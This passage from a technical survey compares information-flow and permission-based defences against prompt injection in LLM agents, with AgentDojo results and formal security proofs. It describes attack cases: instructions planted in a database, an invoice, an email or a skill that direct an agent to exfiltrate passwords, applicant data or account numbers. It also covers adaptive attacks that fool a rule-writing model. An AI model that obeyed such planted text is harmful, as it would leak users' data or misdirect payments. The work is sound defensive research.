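1. It asks the model for a program of a particular type, such as one that may search DBLP and add to the bibliography but do nothing else.
2. It runs the type checker. If the program fails, ELBA sends the error to the model, which tries again.
3. It runs the program.

The program can call another agent and include the information it has gathered so far in the new prompt. ELBA uses such calls to reproduce the usual agent loop, so the model can choose its next action after seeing some data. An agent can't give a subagent more permissions than it has.

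Some rules depend on facts known only while a program is running, such as which website a text came from. ELBA handles these rules with LIO, an existing Haskell library for information-flow control. LIO keeps a current label for each running computation and raises it when the computation reads data. Whenever the computation tries to write or send something, LIO compares the label with what the destination allows.

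Suppose the chemist asks the assistant to read a paper and message a colleague about it. The main agent starts a subagent, which LIO runs as a separate computation with its own label. The subagent's label becomes untrusted when it reads the paper, and it returns a draft message. The main agent receives the draft as a sealed value and passes it unopened to the messaging tool, which checks the recipient and the label on the message. The main agent's label does not change.

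So far this works like the dual-model pattern, except that the subagent keeps its tools and LIO restricts which ones it can still use. After reading the paper, the subagent might look up a second paper that the first one cites, but LIO would block it from changing the laboratory's records. CaMeL's quarantined model could do neither. This flexibility probably helps explain why ELBA completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies.

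Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's type system enforces on ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. The proof treats the model as an arbitrary source of programs, so the result doesn't depend on the model behaving well. The result holds only if the whole application, including the code that handles retries, is written in the language and the developer has described the tools correctly. If the developer labels an open web page as trusted, ELBA will enforce the wrong rule.

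### Permissions drawn from the request

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, start from a less favourable situation, in which an attacker's text already reaches the planner. It can arrive through a tool's description or a "skill", a downloadable package that tells an agent how to do a task. They describe two versions of a skill for sending email. The code is identical, but the safe version's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template for the message, while the malicious version's instructions tell it to copy a password into the message. If a reviewer's method gives both versions the same verdict, the reviewer can't justify removing the later checks from either. Li and colleagues conclude that the decision has to wait until the model proposes an actual call.

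In CaMeL, a capability is a tag on a piece of data, but in PACE it is a permission to act. It limits the action's purpose, resources, arguments and budget, and it lasts for a limited time. The program derives the permission only from the user's authenticated request, so neither a web page nor the model can widen it.

PACE handles each tool call in four phases:

1. It freezes the arguments so that they can't change during the check. It matches them against data from earlier calls, adds the new call to a graph of where data has travelled, and lists the effects the call would have.
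2. It makes two checks. The path check looks for a route through the graph from protected or untrusted data to an unsafe effect, and works out the cheapest way to cut that route. The effect check compares the call's effects with the permission under nine headings, which include confidentiality, budget and whether the permission is still current.
3. It allows the call, blocks it or restricts it, for example by giving read-only access.
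4. It records what happened, so that the next check can take it into account.

Bob's case shows a problem with permissions that come only from the request. The user named Bob but didn't give his address, so the permission can't contain it. To recognise the address, the program would need another source that the attacker can't edit, such as the user's address book.

Li and colleagues prove their full guarantee for a stricter version of PACE than the one they tested. In the strict version, the final action must keep the unsafe route cut, and the program rechecks any call it has altered. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it, and can make certain repairs without another check. It also lets through some reversible, low-impact calls that the permission doesn't cover. In one part of the tests, the path check proposed a cut for 5,842 of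 6,647 calls, so the agent could have done very little without these restorations. The results therefore show how well the looser version works, which the full guarantee doesn't cover.

Even the strict version covers only the routes in PACE's graph. PACE can detect a secret after some standard re-encodings, but it can miss one that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

The three designs place their trust and their checks as follows:

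| Design | What the operator must trust | What the program checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The request, the interpreter, the policies and the tags on tool output | The sources and permitted readers of each argument | Just before each tool call, under a plan written in advance |
| ELBA | Haskell's type checker, LIO, and the developer's types and labels | The types in the model's program, and the labels on data it reads and sends | Types before the program runs, labels while it runs |
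| PACE | The authenticated request, its conversion into a permission, and the descriptions of what each tool does | The routes data has taken, and the effects of the call | Just before each tool call |

### Checking what the planner reads

A check on tool calls limits what an agent does with data but not what a model may read, which is what the domain rule controls. PACE lets the planner read tool output and intervenes at the next call, so the location of a chemical plant could enter the planner's context without breaking any of PACE's rules. ELBA lets a program put text from a tool into a subagent's prompt, and the label then restricts what the subagent can do. Zhou and colleagues' proof likewise concerns the sequence of tool calls with visible effects, not the contents of prompts.

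CaMeL's planner comes closest to satisfying the domain rule, but only because its only inputs are the request, the tool descriptions and, when a program fails, censored error messages. This keeps out both the plant's location and the chemistry, so the planner can't use an unexpected result in one paper to come up with a new search. The quarantined model, however, reads whatever the plan passes to it.

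Even this protection can fail when one agent's output becomes part of another agent's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One queried a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address, then asked the system to send Julie a summary of some applicants on Slack. The instruction didn't change the plans of the database agent or the coordinator. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

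The agents in this experiment had no policies on their tool calls. A policy on outgoing email might have stopped the theft, but it would not have stopped the planner from reading the planted instruction. On the researchers' larger benchmark, only 0.2% of attacks succeeded against agents with separate CaMeLs. The researchers propose splitting each request that one agent sends another into two channels. The receiving planner reads the trusted instructions in the first channel, while the data in the second reaches the receiving program as variables that the planner can't read.

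*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the general principle that the trusted part of a system must check a response before the untrusted part sees it, even when the request was permissible. The paper counts the model as untrusted, so the trusted part must check a tool's output before it enters the model's context. For example, a permissible literature search can still return text that the planner should not read.

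The designs in this section could support such a check. A CaMeL plan calls the quarantined model like a function, so the interpreter could apply a policy to the text in that call. An ELBA developer could define a type for approved text, as in the DBLP example, and allow only that type in a prompt. The language that Garby and colleagues designed already has a command that compares a value's label with a limit and halts the program if the label exceeds it. A developer could place that command before every message to a model. For the nickel paper, the check would admit the preparation method and keep out the plant's location only if an earlier step had separated the two and given them different labels.

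## How are labels carried through a model's output and memory?

A label is useful only if it stays correct while a program works on the data. This is fairly easy in ordinary code. If a line sets c to a + b, the program can trace c to a and b alone. If both are trusted, c is trusted too, even if another variable, d, is untrusted.

A language model leaves no record of which input words shaped which output words. It computes each new word from numbers that depend on every earlier word in its context, and nobody can yet trace that influence reliably. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, a program can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs combined.

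Costa and colleagues apply this assumption to every reply from the model. If the context holds messages m₁ to mₙ, then

label(reply) = label(m₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ) ⊔ label(tool descriptions).

The tool descriptions count because the model reads them too. Costa and colleagues call the rule sound but concede it may be too conservative.

### One untrusted message in twenty

Suppose the catalyst chemist's assistant shows its model every tool result in full. In message 4 of a conversation, a search returned a forum post about drying solvents, which the program labelled untrusted. Everything else from outside the model came from the developer, the chemist or the laboratory's own tools, and is trusted. In message 20, the latest, the chemist asks the assistant to order five grams of nickel chloride from the usual supplier.

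The model replies with the correct call to the ordering tool. The forum post has nothing to do with nickel chloride, and the substance, the amount and the supplier all come from the chemist. But the post is still in the context, so the program labels the call and its arguments untrusted. The policy requires a trusted call for anything that spends money, so the program blocks the order. It would also block a change to the laboratory's records. The chemist can't fix this by repeating the request, because adding another trusted message leaves the combined label untrusted.

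Deleting message 4 would not be enough either, because the model wrote all its later replies after reading the post. Those replies are also untrusted, so the program would have to delete them too. Security researchers call this spread label creep. Label creep also affects secrecy. Once the model has read the secret stock list, everything it writes afterwards is secret.

Hiding the post in a variable would have avoided the problem. The methods below are for text the model has already read or needs to read.

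### Answering again with less

A model often doesn't need everything in its context. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how many people live in New York. The search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted one that gives about 8 million. The trusted page is enough to answer the question, so the answer could be trusted too.

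Their method has four steps:

1. The program runs the model on the full context C and gets an answer y.
2. It picks a more permissive label L′, keeps only the documents at or below that label, and measures how well the model predicts y from those documents alone.
3. If the prediction is almost as good as before, it accepts L′ and tries labels that are more permissive still.
4. It runs the model again on the reduced context and returns the new answer with the new label.

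"Almost as good" means that

U(y given C) − U(y given the reduced context) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the developer chooses and U is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text.

The fourth step preserves the guarantee because the program discards the first answer and the model writes a second one without the excluded documents. The search for a better label can make mistakes, and an attacker can mislead it. If the search excludes a document that the model needed, the answer may be worse, but its label is still correct. One implicit flow remains, because the excluded documents helped determine which label the program chose.

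Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which are now very old. The first test asked for details about invented people, with the facts scattered over 14 documents that each had their own label. There were about 16,000 possible labels, and the search found exactly the right ones for 86% of the questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for 2% of questions with the smaller model and 13% with the larger.

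The second test used pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles. A better label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions. The smaller model found it in 57% of those cases and the larger one in 39%. Of the labels that the smaller model relaxed, 23% left out a source that the correct answer depended on. The third test used 40 short conversations with an agent, and the search improved 17 or 19 of the 20 labels that could be improved, depending on the model.

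The first two results are probably too favorable, because the search used the correct answer instead of one the model had written. The results also depended heavily on λ, and the best value differed between datasets. In the worst case, the number of extra model runs grows exponentially with the number of documents, although two levels of trust require only one extra comparison. An attacker can also add distracting text that prevents the program from finding a better label.

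### Screening the history before each step

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that call tools. Before each step, a screener picks out the parts of the history that the model needs for its next action. The program joins the labels of those parts, hides everything whose label is not at or below the joined label, and lets the model act on what remains. If the policy doesn't allow the proposed call under that label, the program asks the user.

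In the nickel chloride case, the screener should pick the chemist's last message and perhaps the supplier's details. The joined label would then be trusted, so the program would hide the forum post and allow the order.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. In one, a second language model reads the history, which the program has divided into numbered regions, and lists the regions that matter. The other uses attention scores, which estimate how much worse a model would predict an output if a given input word were missing. Commercial models don't expose the internal values needed to compute these scores, so a small open model computes them from the same text. A small neural network then uses the scores to decide whether each region matters, and was right 81% of the time on held-out data.

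Attention scores identify the inputs a tool call depends on less reliably for some models than for others. In the researchers' tests, 14% of the scores for genuine dependencies fell below 0.2 when GPT-4o ran the agent, compared with 44% when Claude did. A low score therefore does not show that an input had no effect.

The researchers also wrote 37 tasks involving shopping, payments and flights, and checked whether the label on each tool call named exactly the right categories of private data. The judging model's labels were right 70% of the time and the attention screener's 57%. Labelling every call with every category would have scored 56.7%. The attention screener still reduced needless requests for confirmation from 30% of cases to 16%, and the judging model reduced them to 8%.

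These errors don't break the guarantee because, as in Siddiqui and colleagues' method, hidden text can't influence the model. A screener that selects too much causes extra requests for confirmation, and one that selects too little leaves the model without information it needs. But the guarantee depends on the original labels being correct. In one test, an injection was in text that the program had labelled trusted, so RTBAS did not track it.

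Screening does not help when an action depends on untrusted text. Many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks ask the agent to read a web page and act on it. Even without an attack, the agent completed only 33% of the Slack tasks with the attention screener and 22% with the judging model. On the banking tasks, either screener roughly doubled the running time and the amount of text processed.

Both methods act too late for the domain rule. Siddiqui and colleagues' model reads every document before the search begins, and the judging model in RTBAS reads the whole history. The screeners also select what the next action needs, which might include a plant's location if the chemist asks where to send a sample. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that if the required label is known in advance, the program can skip the search and retrieve only documents at or below that label. An operator with a fixed domain rule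 knows the label in advance, so the program could do this.

### Tracing influence after the run

Another approach lets the model read everything and traces afterwards where the information went. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines the log of a finished run. For each sensitive tool call, it looks for signs that untrusted text reached the call or caused it.

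NeuroTaint first looks for copied text. It adds a unique code to each tool result, checks whether the code turns up later, and then searches for shared sequences of characters. To catch paraphrases, it compares embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of the source and the tool call's arguments. It repeats this comparison on small sections of the source, since comparing a long page as a whole may miss one hostile sentence.

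If none of this finds a link, NeuroTaint tests whether the source influenced the decision. Suppose a forum post claims that one supplier's nickel chloride is contaminated, and the assistant orders from another supplier. The order contains nothing from the post. NeuroTaint replaces the post with a neutral placeholder and prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. It reports an influence if the model answers no. The result depends on that model's judgement, and the confidence score is also the model's own estimate.

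Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows, a recall of 93.5%, and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 92.1%. Most of the missed flows involved text that the agent had reworded several times or stored in memory. Most of the false alarms came from outputs on the same topic as the source, or from facts that the model could have known already.

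They report a recall of only 54% for FIDES, which is hard to reconcile with the design that Costa and colleagues describe. Once that planner reads untrusted text, it marks everything it writes as untrusted, so it should catch nearly every flow within a session but also raise many false alarms. The version in the comparison instead looked for known paths between labelled tools, and it flagged nothing in four of the twenty agent frameworks. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against conservative labels.

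NeuroTaint isn't guaranteed to catch every flow, and it can't stop one because it analyzes runs only after they finish. It is therefore better suited to investigating incidents than to enforcing rules.

### Labels that outlast a request

An agent with a memory can read something harmful on one day and act on it on another. In *SPA*'s example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and remember the details. An attacker has put a false bank account number in the invoice. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice from the day before. If the agent saved the account number without its label, nothing on Tuesday would show that the number came from an untrusted document.

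SPA stores each result in three parts:

| Part | For the invoice | Where it goes on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The amount and the account number | To the tools and the quarantined model, once the plan is running |
| Label | Untrusted, with its level of secrecy | To the program that checks the plan |
| Description | The format of the data, what it represents and which request produced it | To the planner |

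The planner writes the descriptions itself, except for the data format, before it sees any results. So on Tuesday it can tell, without reading the invoice details, that the agent has them.

For each request, SPA's planner writes the whole plan before any tool runs, as CaMeL's does. The plan can retrieve stored data, call tools, question a quarantined model, display results, branch and loop. The program then works through the plan and calculates a label for each step. If a step uses the values x₁ to xₙ, then

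label(step) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ),

where pc is the combined label of the request and of any conditions that led to the step. Including the conditions covers implicit flows. If a step breaks a tool's policy, SPA rejects the whole plan, and the planner doesn't get a second attempt. Otherwise it could keep revising an unsafe plan until one version passed.

On Tuesday, the program restores the account number's untrusted label. A payment requires trusted inputs, so SPA rejects the plan. SPA would also reject the payment if the invoice were genuine, because Acme's real account number would arrive in the same kind of document.

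This happened often in the tests. With label checks on, one type of attack never succeeded on AgentDojo and succeeded 0.2% of the time on a version with several linked requests. But the share of tasks completed fell from 53% to 29% on AgentDojo and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the linked version. The agent used its memory reliably, retrieving an earlier result that was available and needed 90% of the time with the checks on and 95% with them off.

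SPA calculates labels before the tools run, so a search result's label depends on the search tool and its inputs, not on what the result contains. SPA therefore can't give different labels to a paper's preparation method and the plant's location when both appear in the same result.

### Getting a blocked agent moving again

Labels on a conversation only ever become more restrictive. In *APPA*, a label consists of the set R of people who may read the conversation and a level of trust t. When a new result arrives with the label (R′, t′), the conversation's label becomes

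(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

The set of readers can only shrink, and trust can only fall. *APPA* proves that if the program blocks a call because of low trust or an unauthorised recipient, the agent can't clear the block by reading more. The program therefore looks for other ways to proceed and offers them to the agent.

A person, a fixed rule or another model can have the authority to approve a blocked call, within limits the operator sets in advance. The approval covers one exact call and leaves the conversation's label unchanged, so the next call needs its own approval. A registered program can also transform the data, for example by removing personal details. Some blocks have other causes. For example, if a call is blocked because a workflow step is missing, the agent can clear the block by completing that step.

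The agent can also read untrusted text in a child branch, so that the main conversation keeps its original label and is not restricted. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation, reads the text and returns a value from a fixed set. A manipulated branch can still return a false value from that set, so the operator has to decide whether to trust the answer.

For the nickel chloride order, a branch would have helped only if it had started before the model read message 4. By message 20, the simplest remedy is for the chemist to approve that exact order.

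APPA checks each tool call before and after it runs. Before the call, it works out what the conversation's label would be afterwards, because checking only the current label would allow a tool to read a confidential ledger and email it in a single operation. After the call, APPA checks the actual result before adding it to the context. A domain filter would need to work at this second check, when the program has the text but the model hasn't read it yet.

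Many existing tools have no labels. RTBAS treats unlabelled text as public and trusted, which makes it easy to adopt, but a forgotten label can defeat the protection. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving such text the most restrictive label, which is safe but makes label creep worse. APPA records the label as unknown and lets the data move on until a check depends on the label. A registered program then assigns one, which can't be more permissive than a preset limit. If no such program exists, the check fails. *APPA* proves that this is as safe as labelling everything beforehand, provided the programs assign correct labels.

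Waiting until a label is needed to assign it is a problem under the domain rule, because the model may read the unlabelled text long before then. The operator would have to require a known label at the second check.

In *APPA*'s tests, agents completed 64% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Those runs covered a particular set of policies and attacks, so other attacks might still succeed.

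### Labels that state an amount

The order for nickel chloride and a close summary of the forum post receive the same untrusted label, although the post shaped only the summary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes giving each output a set of graded labels instead, showing how much information it contains about each labelled input. The order might score close to zero for the forum post, and a policy could then allow it. The paper also suggests that signed documentation from a known source could justify a narrower label.

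*GIF* (2026) tries to measure how strongly one part of the input influences a model's output. It makes small changes to that part's numerical representation and measures how far the probabilities of the possible outputs shift. This can identify the passage behind a particular action, whereas an ordinary label covers the whole context. But the method tests only small changes, so a supplier's name might score low even though a different name would have changed the order.

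An operator would also have to decide how much information to let through. A threshold low enough to stop every one-bit answer would block a lot of harmless work, but a higher one would let through a yes-or-no answer about whether the authors' plant is in Belgium. Since small answers add up, the program would have to keep a running total across requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still describes how to carry labels through a language model as an open problem.

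## How well do these designs stop prompt injection, and at what cost?

Researchers have tested several of these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated software and reads data containing hidden instructions meant to divert it. In those tests, checks before tool calls stopped nearly every attack, but the agents also left many legitimate tasks unfinished. A benchmark covers only the attacks that someone thought to include, so some researchers have also proved theorems about what their designs rule out.

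### The attacks in AgentDojo

AgentDojo contains 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in four settings: an office, a travel service, a bank and Slack. A user task is an ordinary request, such as looking up a hotel in Paris and booking a room if its rating is above 4. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as emailing a security code from the user's inbox to an outside address and deleting the original message. The benchmark plants the attacker's instructions in data that the tools return, such as the description of a calendar event. When the agent stops, ordinary code checks whether it has met the user's goal and whether it has met the attacker's.

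Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every injection task in the same setting. Their attack assumes that the attacker knows the agent's tools, so the planted text can specify which calls to make. With GPT-4o as the model, the numbers of successful attacks were:

| Planner | How it treats untrusted tool results | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Shows them to the model | 152 | 0 |
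| Tool Filter | Shows them, after the model has discarded tools it does not expect to need | 20 | Not tested |
| Variable passing | Hides them, with no way to read them | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | Hides them, but lets the planner inspect them | 21 | 0 |

Hiding data alone did not make FIDES safe. Its planner can read a hidden message with the inspect tool, and without the checks nothing stops it from acting on what it reads. Without the checks, FIDES did no better than Tool Filter, which offers no guarantee.

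The attacks were not especially strong. In the bank setting, which pairs 16 user tasks with nine attacks, 48 of the 144 attempts (one in three) succeeded against the basic planner, although Costa and colleagues write that almost all of the attacks succeeded against it.

The zeros also depend on what counts as a success. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on, but Costa and colleagues rejected all three on examination. Across the planners, they found that the benchmark sometimes counted calls that the agent requested but the program then blocked. It also counted some actions that the policy allowed, such as creating a calendar event with no other participants, and some attacks that changed only the agent's words, such as making it tell the user that a place was gorgeous and worth a visit. FIDES labels such text as untrusted but does not try to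 prevent it, so the attacker still benefits if the user takes the advice.

The tests used looser policies than the rule that requires both a tool call and its arguments to be trusted. The policy for sending money checked only whether the decision to make the call was trusted. If a trusted plan took an account number from a hidden invoice, the program would allow the transfer even if an attacker had written the number. CaMeL's designers found this same weakness in the dual-model pattern, and the zero in the table does not show that FIDES, as tested, was free of it.

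### Unfinished tasks

The checks block some legitimate work because a program can't distinguish harmless untrusted messages from hostile ones. The table shows the share of user tasks that each planner completed without an attack. The second column gives the share for data-independent tasks, which one fixed plan can solve.

| Setting | Data-independent tasks | Basic, no checks (GPT-4o) | Basic, checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES, checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES, checks (o1) |
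|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 95% | 75% | 37% | 59% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 90% | 70% | 73% | 41% | 68% |
| Bank | 56% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 57% | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

With GPT-4o and the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner, averaged over the four settings. With o1, the advantage was 16 points. Travel was the exception. The policies allow many travel tools to run after the model has read untrusted text, as long as no secret leaks, so the basic planner could still use them, while GPT-4o made mistakes with FIDES's variables.

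The drop in completed tasks is much larger when FIDES is compared with an unprotected agent. With o1, the basic planner without checks completed 84% of tasks on average, while FIDES with checks completed 61%. Costa and colleagues also report a gap of only 6.3%, but that is for FIDES with its checks turned off, when it cannot guarantee that attacks will fail.

A better model would complete more tasks under these policies, but not all of them. Costa and colleagues expect an ideal model to complete every data-independent task. o1 already completed that share of tasks in the bank setting and came within three percentage points of it in Slack. Most of the remaining tasks in those two settings depend on untrusted data. Many of the bank tasks, for example, ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, but once the agent has read the file, the program blocks it from making a payment or changing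 the user's details. Completing those tasks would require different labels or exceptions to the policies. In the office and travel settings, most failures came from how the model handled the tools, so a better model could help more there.

With GPT-4o, FIDES completed about half the tasks with or without an attack, while the unprotected planner's completion rate fell from 84% to 72% under attack. When FIDES blocks a call, it gives the planner the reason, so the planner can return to the user's task.

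### Labels taken from the attacks

AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it. If an attack used the body of one email, for example, they treated the bodies of all emails as untrusted. They did this to get a clear baseline, but it meant the labels covered every place an attack could appear. A real operator has to guess where attacks will come from, and a wrong guess leaves hostile text marked as trusted.

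The method may also have made FIDES look more useful than it would be in practice. The amounts and dates of bank transactions stayed trusted, so the planner could read them and still make payments. Outsiders can influence those fields too, since anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount. If a cautious operator labeled them untrusted, FIDES would hide more data and probably complete fewer tasks.

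The tests also left out constrained answers and never hid data for being secret, so the results don't show how well either would work.

### A bank agent that rehearses

Garby and colleagues tested an agent named Randori on AgentDojo's bank tasks. They wrote it in LLMbda, their small programming language in which every value carries a label. These labels complicate retrying a failed plan. If a plan fails after reading untrusted data, the error message is also untrusted, and so is any plan the model writes in response. A policy that requires a trusted payment would then block the corrected plan.

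Randori avoids this by rehearsing in a simulated bank. The program can trust the simulated bank's responses because no outsider wrote them. The model revises its plan there until the plan runs without errors, and the program then runs the finished plan once on the real account. The plan may endorse untrusted values, but the model has to write those endorsements before it sees any real data.

Garby and colleagues ran each pair of user task and attack three times, with the label checks always on, and also ran CaMeL for comparison:

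| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsements | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsements | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
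| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

With endorsements, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and CaMeL's completion rate fell by nearly half with policies on. The comparison is rough because there are only 16 user tasks, which makes the margins of error about 20 percentage points or more on either side, and because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies.

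Even without any policies, CaMeL stopped all but five of 622 attacks, because its plans are fixed in advance. The policies guard against changed values, such as the false address in Bob's case, but few of the attacks that CaMeL faced seem to have succeeded that way. The benchmark therefore measures the policies' drawbacks much better than their benefits.

Endorsements raised Randori's completion rate by 10 to 12 points, at the price of trusting values that an attacker may have written.

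### An attacker who knows the defence

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so they can't adjust to a defence. Defences that train or filter the model also looked strong against fixed attacks, until Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve of them using knowledge of how each worked, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred.

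The paper argues that defences outside the model need the same kind of test, and it reports a small test of Progent. Progent doesn't track where data came from. It compares each tool call with a list of permitted calls and arguments, which a second language model writes and updates. The attack targeted this second model. It described the malicious action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, to try to get the model to add the action to the list.

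The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and attempted eight user tasks in each of three settings. The researchers ran the whole test three times and averaged the results:

| Condition | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the attack, but the attack may have been weak. Wording that made the action look routine to the model that updates the list probably also made the agent less likely to carry it out. In the office setting, the agent ignored every injection even without a defence, so that third of the test provides no evidence about Progent's protection. The three runs used identical tasks and settings, so their close agreement shows only that the result can be reproduced. LaunchSafe, the company behind the test,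 develops security tools for agents and describes the results as preliminary.

An attack on FIDES or CaMeL would need a different target, because neither uses a model to write its rules during a task. The paper suggests forging the source of data, persuading the user to approve a bad call, using only permitted calls, and looking for information that leaks through the agent's choices. The researchers tried none of these, so their result gives little reason for confidence in label-based designs.

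### Time and computing

The protected agents also need more computing. In LaunchSafe's test, Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model had to write the rules and reconsider them after tool calls. According to the paper, CaMeL's designers reported that it used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as an ordinary agent. They also reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack across all of AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That drop is much smaller than the one Garby and colleagues found on the bank tasks alone, which suggests that the effect of CaMeL's policies on task completion varies a lot with the tasks and the model.

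Costa and colleagues give no such ratio for FIDES. Each question to its quarantined model adds a turn, and the planner sends one question at a time. Costa and colleagues expect that grouping questions and running several tool calls at once would reduce the delay.

A design that restricts the planner to numbers and fixed choices can cause a much greater loss in completed tasks, as it did for the software-repair agent that Jacob and colleagues tested. Their shopping and calendar agents completed no fewer tasks under the restriction, so the loss depends mainly on how much of the useful information fits into the permitted answers.

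### Explicit secrecy for FIDES

A proof can cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has tried. Costa and colleagues prove that their label-tracking method enforces explicit secrecy, a property that rules out copying a secret into a public place.

Suppose the catalyst chemist's assistant reads the laboratory's secret stock list and then searches a public database. Record the sequence of tool calls and replay exactly that sequence with a different stock list. Explicit secrecy requires everything the public can see to come out the same. In symbols, let g be the combined effect of the recorded calls on stored data, and let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of that data with the same public contents. Then

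g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also have the same public contents.

If the assistant had pasted the stock figure into its query, the two replays would produce different queries, and the property would fail. But the replay keeps the sequence of calls fixed, so the theorem doesn't cover implicit flows, such as a search that the assistant makes only when stock is low.

The proof assumes that the model is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. It also assumes that the labels are correct, that the account of what each tool reads and writes is accurate, and that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The attacker must not see the model's inputs and outputs. The theorem does not cover timing or the size of network messages. Because the theorem concerns secrets, it does not by itself show that an agent will ignore an injected command. To guard against injected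 commands, FIDES relies on a separate check that the decision to make a call is trusted.

### Noninterference for LLMbda

Garby and colleagues prove a stronger property, a form of noninterference, for every program in their language, including programs that ask a model to write code and then run that code. The theorem covers the implicit flows that explicit secrecy leaves out, because the program's choice of action also carries a label.

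A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs with identical inputs can end differently. The theorem therefore compares the probability of each public result in two runs that have the same public data but different stock lists. Ideally, the probabilities would be equal, but a failed label check can stop the program, and whether it stops may depend on the secret stock list. The theorem allows only the differences in probability that stopping could explain.

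Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two runs fail to finish, and let Δ be half the sum of the differences in probability between the two runs, over all public results. Then

Δ ≤ (p₁ + p₂) / 2.

If both runs always finish, Δ is zero and the public results have exactly the same probabilities. If one run fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, Δ is at most 0.15. An observer who could restart the program many times might still learn something from the failures.

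The same theorem applies to trust. If the two runs differ in attacker text instead of secrets, the trusted results must satisfy the same bound. The proof holds even if the model misbehaves, but it assumes that data from outside is labelled correctly and that the model's answer depends only on the conversation sent to it. A model service that remembered other users' conversations would violate the second assumption. Garby and colleagues checked the proof by computer. It includes the program that enforces the labels, but not the code that contacts the model over the network.

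Endorsements change what the theorem guarantees. A second theorem shows that they can't cause secrets to leak, whatever untrusted text the attacker writes. But endorsements are meant to let untrusted values affect trusted actions, so an attacker can influence those actions through an endorsed value. The evidence that the version of Randori with endorsements resists injected commands therefore comes from the benchmark, not the proof.

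### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

Noninterference can be too strict for an assistant that is supposed to reveal something. A calendar assistant might answer meeting requests with the user's free times, even when a stranger asks. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys injected text. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets,

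the attacker can tell them apart using the real agent ⇒ the attacker can tell them apart using the reference agent.

The attacker may send the reference agent a different message, so an assistant that obeys a stranger's injected command to "send your calendar" still counts as secure, since the stranger could have obtained the calendar with a genuine meeting request. The assistant is not secure if the injection makes it add a password reset code, because no meeting request would have produced the code.

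This definition can be too weak. Suppose the reference agent lets the attacker guess a secret once and answers only whether the guess was right, while an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. The real agent still meets the definition, because for any two secrets, some guess to the reference agent would tell them apart. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules out this case.

His main theorem concerns a fence, a rule that permanently removes certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the fence covers every tool an injection could call, every plan is relatively secure, even under the stricter version. Suppose an assistant looks up the user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. The email tells it to open a web address that contains the account number. The fence removes the assistant's web tool when it reads the email, so the injected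 call fails. The summary is unaffected because the plan never needed the web.

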